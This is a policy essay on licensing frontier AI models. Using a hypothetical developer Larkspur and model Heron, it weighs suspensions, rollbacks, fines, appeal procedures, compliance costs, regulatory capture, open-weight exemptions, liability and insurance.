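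The best time to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes requiring developers to demonstrate more safety as they make a model more open. Larkspur could, for example, offer Heron as a hosted service for six months and publish the weights only if no serious problem emerged. But this approach would do little about developers abroad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that cheap Chinese open-weight models could become widely embedded in Britain's economy, and regulators there could do little to reverse this.

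### When hospitals and banks depend on the model

Suspending a model also hurts its customers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after Italy's action against ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also used tools to get around the block more often.

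ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and Italians could work without it. A hospital that had built Heron into its appointments, records and prescriptions would find it much harder to work without the system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns about businesses losing a model they rely on.

Suppose regulators find a serious flaw in Heron that will take two weeks to fix. They estimate a 1% chance that leaving Heron on during that time will lead to a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If a shutdown would cost customers $200 million a day, or $2.8 billion in total, regulators who compare the two figures will leave Heron on. Larkspur can do the same calculation, so it has less reason to fear a suspension. The threat weakens as Heron becomes more widely used, even though its flaws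 can then do more damage.

If customers have prepared a replacement and a shutdown costs them only $50 million a day, the total falls to $700 million and suspension becomes worthwhile. Regulators can therefore make their threat more credible by ensuring that important customers can manage without the model. The EU already requires banks to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. A licensing law could require hospitals and power companies to practise switching away from Heron once a year.

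Switching to a competitor may not be enough, because rivals might not have the chips to take all of Heron's customers on the same day. A better backup would be an earlier approved version of Heron, which could run on the servers freed by the suspension.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

Regulators can restrict Heron without shutting it down. The Kill Switch Act lists several milder measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and returning to an earlier version. FRONTIER orders could cover only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model.

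| Remedy | How it might apply to Heron | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Only approved security companies can use its hacking tools | Attackers may steal an approved company's account |
| Capped use | Each account can make 200 requests a day | Attackers can open many accounts |
| Rollback | Customers get the last version that passed its tests | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
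| Suspension with exemptions | Hospitals keep access while most customers lose it | Officials may favour some customers |
| Conditions on the next model | Larkspur must fix its security before releasing a successor | Heron itself remains as dangerous as before |

California tried a milder measure on Cruise before suspending its permits. In August 2023, after a crash with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its driverless fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars during the day and 150 at night. This reduced the number of people at risk but did not prevent the accident in October.

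Rollback can be quick for a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and returning everyone to the earlier version took about a day. Regulators should require developers to keep the last approved version ready to restore.

Most of these measures do not work on an open-weight model, because users can keep whichever version they prefer. The regulator can still put conditions on the developer's next model. A government dealing with an uncooperative foreign developer can at least stop its own departments from using the model. For an internal model, it could disconnect the model from the internet, limit the number of employees who use it, or require a person to approve each important action.

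*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that the law should specify in advance what each risk level requires, because a promise that a developer "may pause development if necessary" is too vague. In Ayobami's example, a developer could release a model at the third of four risk levels only if safeguards reduced the risk enough. If a model seemed likely to reach the fourth level before its next tests, the developer would have to stop developing it until suitable safeguards were in place. Rules like these would also give officials less discretion to treat one company more harshly than another. They should include an emergency exception, since nobody can predict every kind of failure.

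### What a fine of $1 million a day would do

The July text of FRONTIER sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting or verification rules. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or roughly $185 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would therefore take about 0.5% of its daily revenue.

The table shows each fine as a share of a company's daily revenue. Larkspur's revenue is $8 billion a year, and the small frontier developer's is $50 million.

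| Maximum daily fine | Anthropic | Larkspur | Small frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, for breaking FRONTIER's reporting or verification rules | 0.5% | 4.6% | 730% for reporting; verification rules do not apply |
| $2 million, for most violations of the Kill Switch Act | 1.1% | 9.1% | Not covered |
| $10 million, for defying a FRONTIER emergency order | 5.4% | 46% | 7,300% |
| $20 million, for defying a Kill Switch Act order | 11% | 91% | Not covered |

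These are maximum fines, and several violations at once would multiply them. The fines would also matter more to a company with high costs, because less of its revenue is profit. But a flat fine could bankrupt a small company while hardly affecting the largest ones, whose models may do the most damage.

The EU avoids some of this problem by linking its maximum fine to turnover. A fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. That would be $240 million for Larkspur and about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A single fine of $1 million a day would take more than five years to reach $2 billion. But the EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, so if a company's revenue had grown tenfold since then, the maximum fine would be about one day's current revenue.

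A fine deters a company only if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Larkspur could release Heron 30 days early by skipping a required check, and earn $6 million a day in profit. It would gain $180 million and pay at most $30 million in fines for that violation. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $12 million a day to make cheating unprofitable.

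Obeying a stop order usually costs a company far more than the fine for ignoring it. If Anthropic had to shut down all its models, it would lose about $185 million a day, whereas defying FRONTIER would cost it $10 million a day. The fine alone would not make the company obey, so the bill's other penalties are essential. A court could order compliance, and executives who wilfully broke the order could go to prison. These threats are much less effective against executives who live abroad.

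### Appeals and the cost of being wrong

An authority that waits for a full hearing may let an attack continue for months, but if it acts immediately, it may shut down a safe model because of a mistake. To avoid both problems, the July text of FRONTIER makes temporary orders easy to issue but hard to extend.

The secretary would normally have to warn Larkspur and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a temporary order. If the danger was too urgent, the secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing. Suppose Larkspur receives an order on 1 March:

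1. It has until 11 March to request a hearing.
2. If it waits until that day, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary must share the evidence behind the order and justify it.
3. The order lapses on 15 April unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which can last for 90 days.
4. Larkspur can then ask a federal district court to overturn the final order.

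Before the final order, the courts could consider only constitutional claims, so Larkspur could lose Heron for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was adequate. If Heron brought in half of Larkspur's revenue, those six weeks would cost the company about $490 million, and the bill offers no compensation for mistaken orders. The secretary could also choose the officer who ran the hearing, so the department would largely be reviewing its own decision.

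The Kill Switch Act offers a quicker but weaker internal review. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. But the developer could challenge the order in a federal appeals court immediately.

Combining the faster parts of both bills would work better. The secretary could stop Heron at once on limited evidence but would have to give Larkspur written reasons within three days. A judge with security clearance would review the evidence within ten days, and the order would lapse unless the government showed by then that the danger was probably real. Classified evidence or complicated tests might justify one short extension. A wrongly suspended model would usually be available again within two weeks, and officials could still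 act in the first hour of an attack.

FRONTIER would also forbid any federal official, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the courts enforced that clause, the government could not avoid the bill's deadlines by sending another export control letter.

The procedure matters less for open-weight models. A wrongful ban can still hurt a developer that sells services based on its model, but if the government wins on appeal, it cannot recall copies that spread during the case. A judge should therefore be more willing to delay the publication of weights during an appeal than to keep a hosted service offline.

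### Getting the model back

A suspended developer needs to know what it must fix. On 11 April 2023, Italy's regulator gave OpenAI a list of requirements, including clearer information about how it used people's data, a way for people to object to that use, and age checks. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period and that it would appeal.

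Privacy notices are easier to fix than dangerous behaviour. Boeing took 20 months to get the 737 MAX back into service, even though investigators understood the software fault. If an attacker has tricked Heron into helping with a cyberattack, Larkspur must show that similar tricks no longer work, not just block the exact words the attacker used. By the rule of three, Larkspur would need 3,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds.

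A FRONTIER order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would have to lift it when Larkspur met those conditions or the danger passed, and to answer an application within 14 days. Requirements like these prevent a temporary suspension from becoming a permanent ban through neglect. Provisional licences, by contrast, can benefit from lapsing by default, since an expiry date would have avoided the long delay in withdrawing Makena.

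Larkspur could restore Heron to 1% of its users first, watch for a week and then expand access. The regulator could similarly reconnect an internal model to company systems one at a time, inspecting each connection first. A foreign developer could agree to outside monitoring in exchange for getting its app back. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it.

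## What would licensing cost, and would other rules do better?

Licensing would make it easier to stop dangerous models, but it would also delay harmless ones. Critics add that it would protect the largest developers, give them influence over their regulator, discourage open-weight models and help foreign rivals. Many would rather rely on lawsuits or voluntary testing, which cost less but do less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

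### How long models would wait

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, argues that federal reviews are too slow for AI and points out that reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The centre's parent organisation receives money from technology companies, which would face the delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could cost more than delaying a medicine, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy.

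The delays of 2026 were much shorter:

| Model | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June after the export order, back on 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June; some US organisations cleared on 26 June | 2 weeks for them, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited launch on 26 June, public launch on 9 July | 13 days |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Shared with the government before release | None reported |
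| Anthropic's next model | Delayed by the company itself in November | 6 weeks or more |

Anthropic chose the last delay itself, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and it was longer than the government's delays to Fable and GPT-5.6. These figures probably understate how long a licence would take, because officials reviewed only a few models and did not have to publish standards, give written reasons or hear appeals. The administration's unpublished August framework allowed 30 days for a review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

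Reviews can also make a product less useful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company added a filter to satisfy the government. The filter blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, attackers lost very little during the 19 days when users went without a good tool.

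The GPT-5.6 review may have achieved more. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But he had good reason to praise the officials, since they would review his next model.

### Defenders who need the model first

Delaying a model's release can be dangerous when the model helps to repair software. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept its best tools from cyber defenders and others, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

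Suppose Heron is ready on 1 March and defenders can use it to fix 20 serious flaws a day. Criminals will get an equally capable model on 1 June. If defenders start immediately, they have 92 days and can fix 1,840 flaws. If a review keeps Heron from everyone until 1 April, they have 61 days and can fix only 1,220.

Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Anthropic had already done this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use the model to improve their security. If a licensing law allowed such early access, Heron's defenders would keep their 92 days while the regulator examined the public version. A small hospital without early access would still have to wait, or rely on its software suppliers to fix the flaws.

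### What compliance would cost

The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act concern high-risk uses such as hiring tools, not frontier models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the draft law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, a think tank that had worked on the European Commission's own cost study, replied that this estimate misused its figures. Its highest estimates applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had not already been doing any of the required work.

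The American state laws on frontier models mostly require documents that leading developers already published, so the extra cost to those companies should be small. A licence would require more. Suppose Larkspur pays 50 people $400,000 each to prepare and maintain Heron's safety case, and spends another $10 million on trials and outside reviewers. The total of $30 million is less than 0.4% of Larkspur's annual revenue.

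Waiting would cost Larkspur much more. If Heron would earn $6 million a day in profit, a 30-day review would delay $180 million, six times the cost of the safety work. Larkspur may never recover that money if a better model replaces Heron on the same date as it would have without the review. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden should therefore focus on deciding quickly, even if it has to charge higher fees to hire more reviewers.

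### Protection for the largest companies

The same $30 million would take 60% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million a year. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb such costs far more easily than their smaller competitors. It quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Licensing could also make products more alike, because every company would have to design for the same tests.

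Anthropic's proposal attracts this criticism because the company already employs many of the people and runs many of the tests that the law would require. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* warns of a "permissioned frontier", where small laboratories can experiment freely until they become serious competitors. Khan similarly calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier.

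Privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers also became about 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to smaller firms.

A high threshold answers much of the objection. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That is probably fewer than a dozen American companies. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the others building frontier models. Safety work costing $30 million would add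 3% to a $1 billion research budget. The price of chips keeps far more start-ups away from the frontier than a licence would.

The threshold does not help a company that has just crossed it and has few customers to share the cost. Congress could phase in such a company's duties or pay for its first set of tests. The FDA already waives the application fee for many small companies' first drugs.

### Who would influence the regulator

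Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the companies it is supposed to control. AI regulation is especially vulnerable because few people outside those companies can judge their work. Tech Policy Press notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is not how an independent examiner would usually be described. A regulator would need to hire from the AI companies, and its staff might hope to go back to them.

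Companies could also gain influence by helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". A company that did badly on a hacking test might persuade CAISI that the test was unrealistic, and nobody outside would know enough to object.

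Google would give industry a more formal role. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 and discussed it with rival laboratories and the White House, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* says such a body could check companies' security practices and incident plans before a release, and oversee annual audits of their procedures. The body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but a company might follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

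ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must have the final say over the standards. It says all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI has industry ties too, since its president helps lead a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic.

Capture also threatens the alternatives to licensing, because developers write their own disclosures and usually pay their own auditors. But a captured licensing agency can do more harm than a captured disclosure office, because it can keep competitors out as well as approve systems from developers it favours. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, assigning highly rated ones at random and making them wait before taking jobs with developers. A licensing law should apply the same rules to the agency's officials.

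The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an approval agency to suffer from regulatory capture and political favouritism. Yet it considers the secretive reviews of 2026 worse in some ways than formal licensing. So even a flawed licensing law might improve on current practice, provided it replaced the private requests.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study its inner workings. Competition from free models also keeps prices down. A strict licence could end many of these benefits. If it required developers to monitor every user and be able to shut the model down, nobody could legally publish the weights of a covered model.

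The August framework avoided the problem because, Axios reported, it covered only closed-source models and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's incident-reporting plan, since a developer cannot see what happens to copies of its model on other people's computers.

An exemption like this could backfire. If Larkspur had to wait 30 days to sell access to Heron but could publish the weights immediately, it would have a reason to choose the release that nobody can reverse. It would be better to exempt open models that are well below the danger thresholds, and to judge more capable ones by how much they add to what people can already download. A university could then publish an ordinary language model without a licence, while Larkspur would have to show that attackers could do little more with Heron's weights than with models they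 already had.

### Losing ground to other countries

Castro argues that American companies would bear the cost of approval while foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions, and that determined attackers would download foreign models. But the James Madison Institute, which opposes American vetting, describes how Chinese regulators turned a light registration process into a licensing regime by withholding approval until models met their safety and ideological demands. Those rules slow the launch of public chatbots in China but do much less to stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights that Americans can use.

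The effect on America's lead depends on whether developers may use a model while it is under review. Suppose Larkspur is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival and finishes four models a year, each of which helps to build the next. If its engineers can use each model during a 30-day review, the public gets every model a month late but Larkspur's research continues at full speed. If they can't, and work on the next model stops, Larkspur loses 120 days a year and its lead would disappear in about 18 months.

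This worry has a real basis, because the August framework limited employees' access to models during the review and required secure storage and detailed logs. These precautions make sense for a model that might escape or be worth stealing, but they make a licence far more expensive. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting a small team continue its research on an isolated network.

Security rules could also protect the lead. A rival that stole Heron's weights would catch up immediately, which would be a bigger loss than the delay from several 30-day reviews. And a foreign company selling a hosted model to Americans would need the same licence as Larkspur.

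### Lawsuits and insurance

Lyons prefers to let companies regulate themselves and face lawsuits when they fail. Court cases would gradually show which products and design choices cause injury, and industry standards could develop from the results. This could work well for harms that happen often, such as bad medical advice, but it works badly for a disaster that happens once.

Suppose strict liability applies, so Larkspur must pay for any harm Heron causes even if it was careful. The whole company is worth $100 billion. There is a 0.1% chance that Heron will contribute to a pandemic costing $2 trillion, and a $200 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.02%. The safeguard is worth

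*(0.001 − 0.0002) × $2 trillion = $1.6 billion*

to society, eight times its price. But, as in Shavell's model, the company's own value caps its loss, so to its owners the safeguard is worth only

*(0.001 − 0.0002) × $100 billion = $80 million*.

Larkspur saves money by leaving the safeguard out, even if every victim is certain to sue and win. The risk to its reputation does not change this, because the $100 billion already includes everything its owners could lose. The company would have to be worth at least $250 billion before liability alone made the safeguard worth buying.

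Legislators could require insurance to fill the gap. An insurer liable for $250 billion would charge Larkspur about $200 million more without the safeguard, so Larkspur would have a reason to buy the safeguard. But insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover for a danger with no record of past claims. American nuclear plants carry about $500 million of private insurance each, and a pool funded by the whole industry raises the total to roughly $16 billion per accident. With $16 billion of cover, Larkspur would have reason to spend only about $13 million on Heron's safeguard. Compulsory insurance would still help to compensate victims of smaller accidents, and insurers might insist on basic precautions.

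The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. The company would then pay while it still had money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can estimate the chance of something much worse.

### Disclosure, company duties and staged release

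Disclosure is cheap and can begin quickly, but a company can comply without revealing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which meets California's requirements with a minimal description of how it manages risk. Audits should make disclosure more reliable, and he thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and minimum quality could stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Starting with disclosure would let a federal agency build expertise before it had to make harder decisions.

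ARI (2026) would require developers' published safety frameworks to meet minimum federal standards. Company-wide duties like this avoid a queue before each release, but they don't show whether a particular model is safe, so ARI would also require each model to pass an evaluation.

In a staged release, the first users are those whom the developer or the government has vetted. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Staged release limits the damage if something goes wrong and gives defenders a head start, but it provides limited evidence about misuse. If 1,000 vetted companies use Heron for a month without trouble, Larkspur still won't know what criminals would do with it, because the vetting kept them out.

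The rules differ in how they would affect Larkspur's decision about the $200 million safeguard:

| Rule | Would Larkspur buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | No, because it saves the owners only $80 million |
| Compulsory insurance | Only with cover of about $250 billion |
| Disclosure with audits | Perhaps, if customers or investors object to its absence |
| Duties on the company | Yes, if the government's standards require it |
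| Staged release | Not at first, but it might need the safeguard to reach the general public |
| Licence | Yes, if the regulator knows it is needed and refuses approval without it |

Company duties and a licence can require the safeguard directly, regardless of what Larkspur could pay after a disaster, but only if officials recognise the danger in advance.

### When an approval is wrong

If officials miss a danger, their approval may make matters worse. Lyons argues that certifying a model gives "at most a false sense of security", because even its developers cannot predict everything it will do. Carpenter (2024) lists deep uncertainty about AI's harms among the reasons drug-style approval fits frontier models badly. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", but customers may take an official approval as fact.

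Suppose five in every 100 models are dangerous. Without licensing, hospitals, banks and other customers test models themselves and reject 60% of the dangerous ones, so two get into use. The table shows what happens if a regulator reviews the models first:

| Dangerous models the regulator catches | In use if customers stop checking | In use if customers keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
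| 70% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

A regulator that catches half the dangerous models leaves society worse off than having no licence at all if everyone else stops checking and would have caught more than half. And if a single regulator's biology tests omit one route to a weapon, it will miss that route in every company's model, whereas separate customers and auditors might have noticed different problems.

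Approval can also limit people's ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocked many state lawsuits over its safety. The case concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure. If an AI statute had the same effect, a mistaken approval of Heron would remove the threat of lawsuits when it was most needed. ARI agrees with Anthropic that compliance should not bring immunity.

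A regulator could also state more precisely what it had approved. Heron's licence could state that the model had passed certain hacking and biology tests with its filters on, and that nobody had tested it for managing a hospital's prescriptions. The hospital would then know which checks it still had to do.
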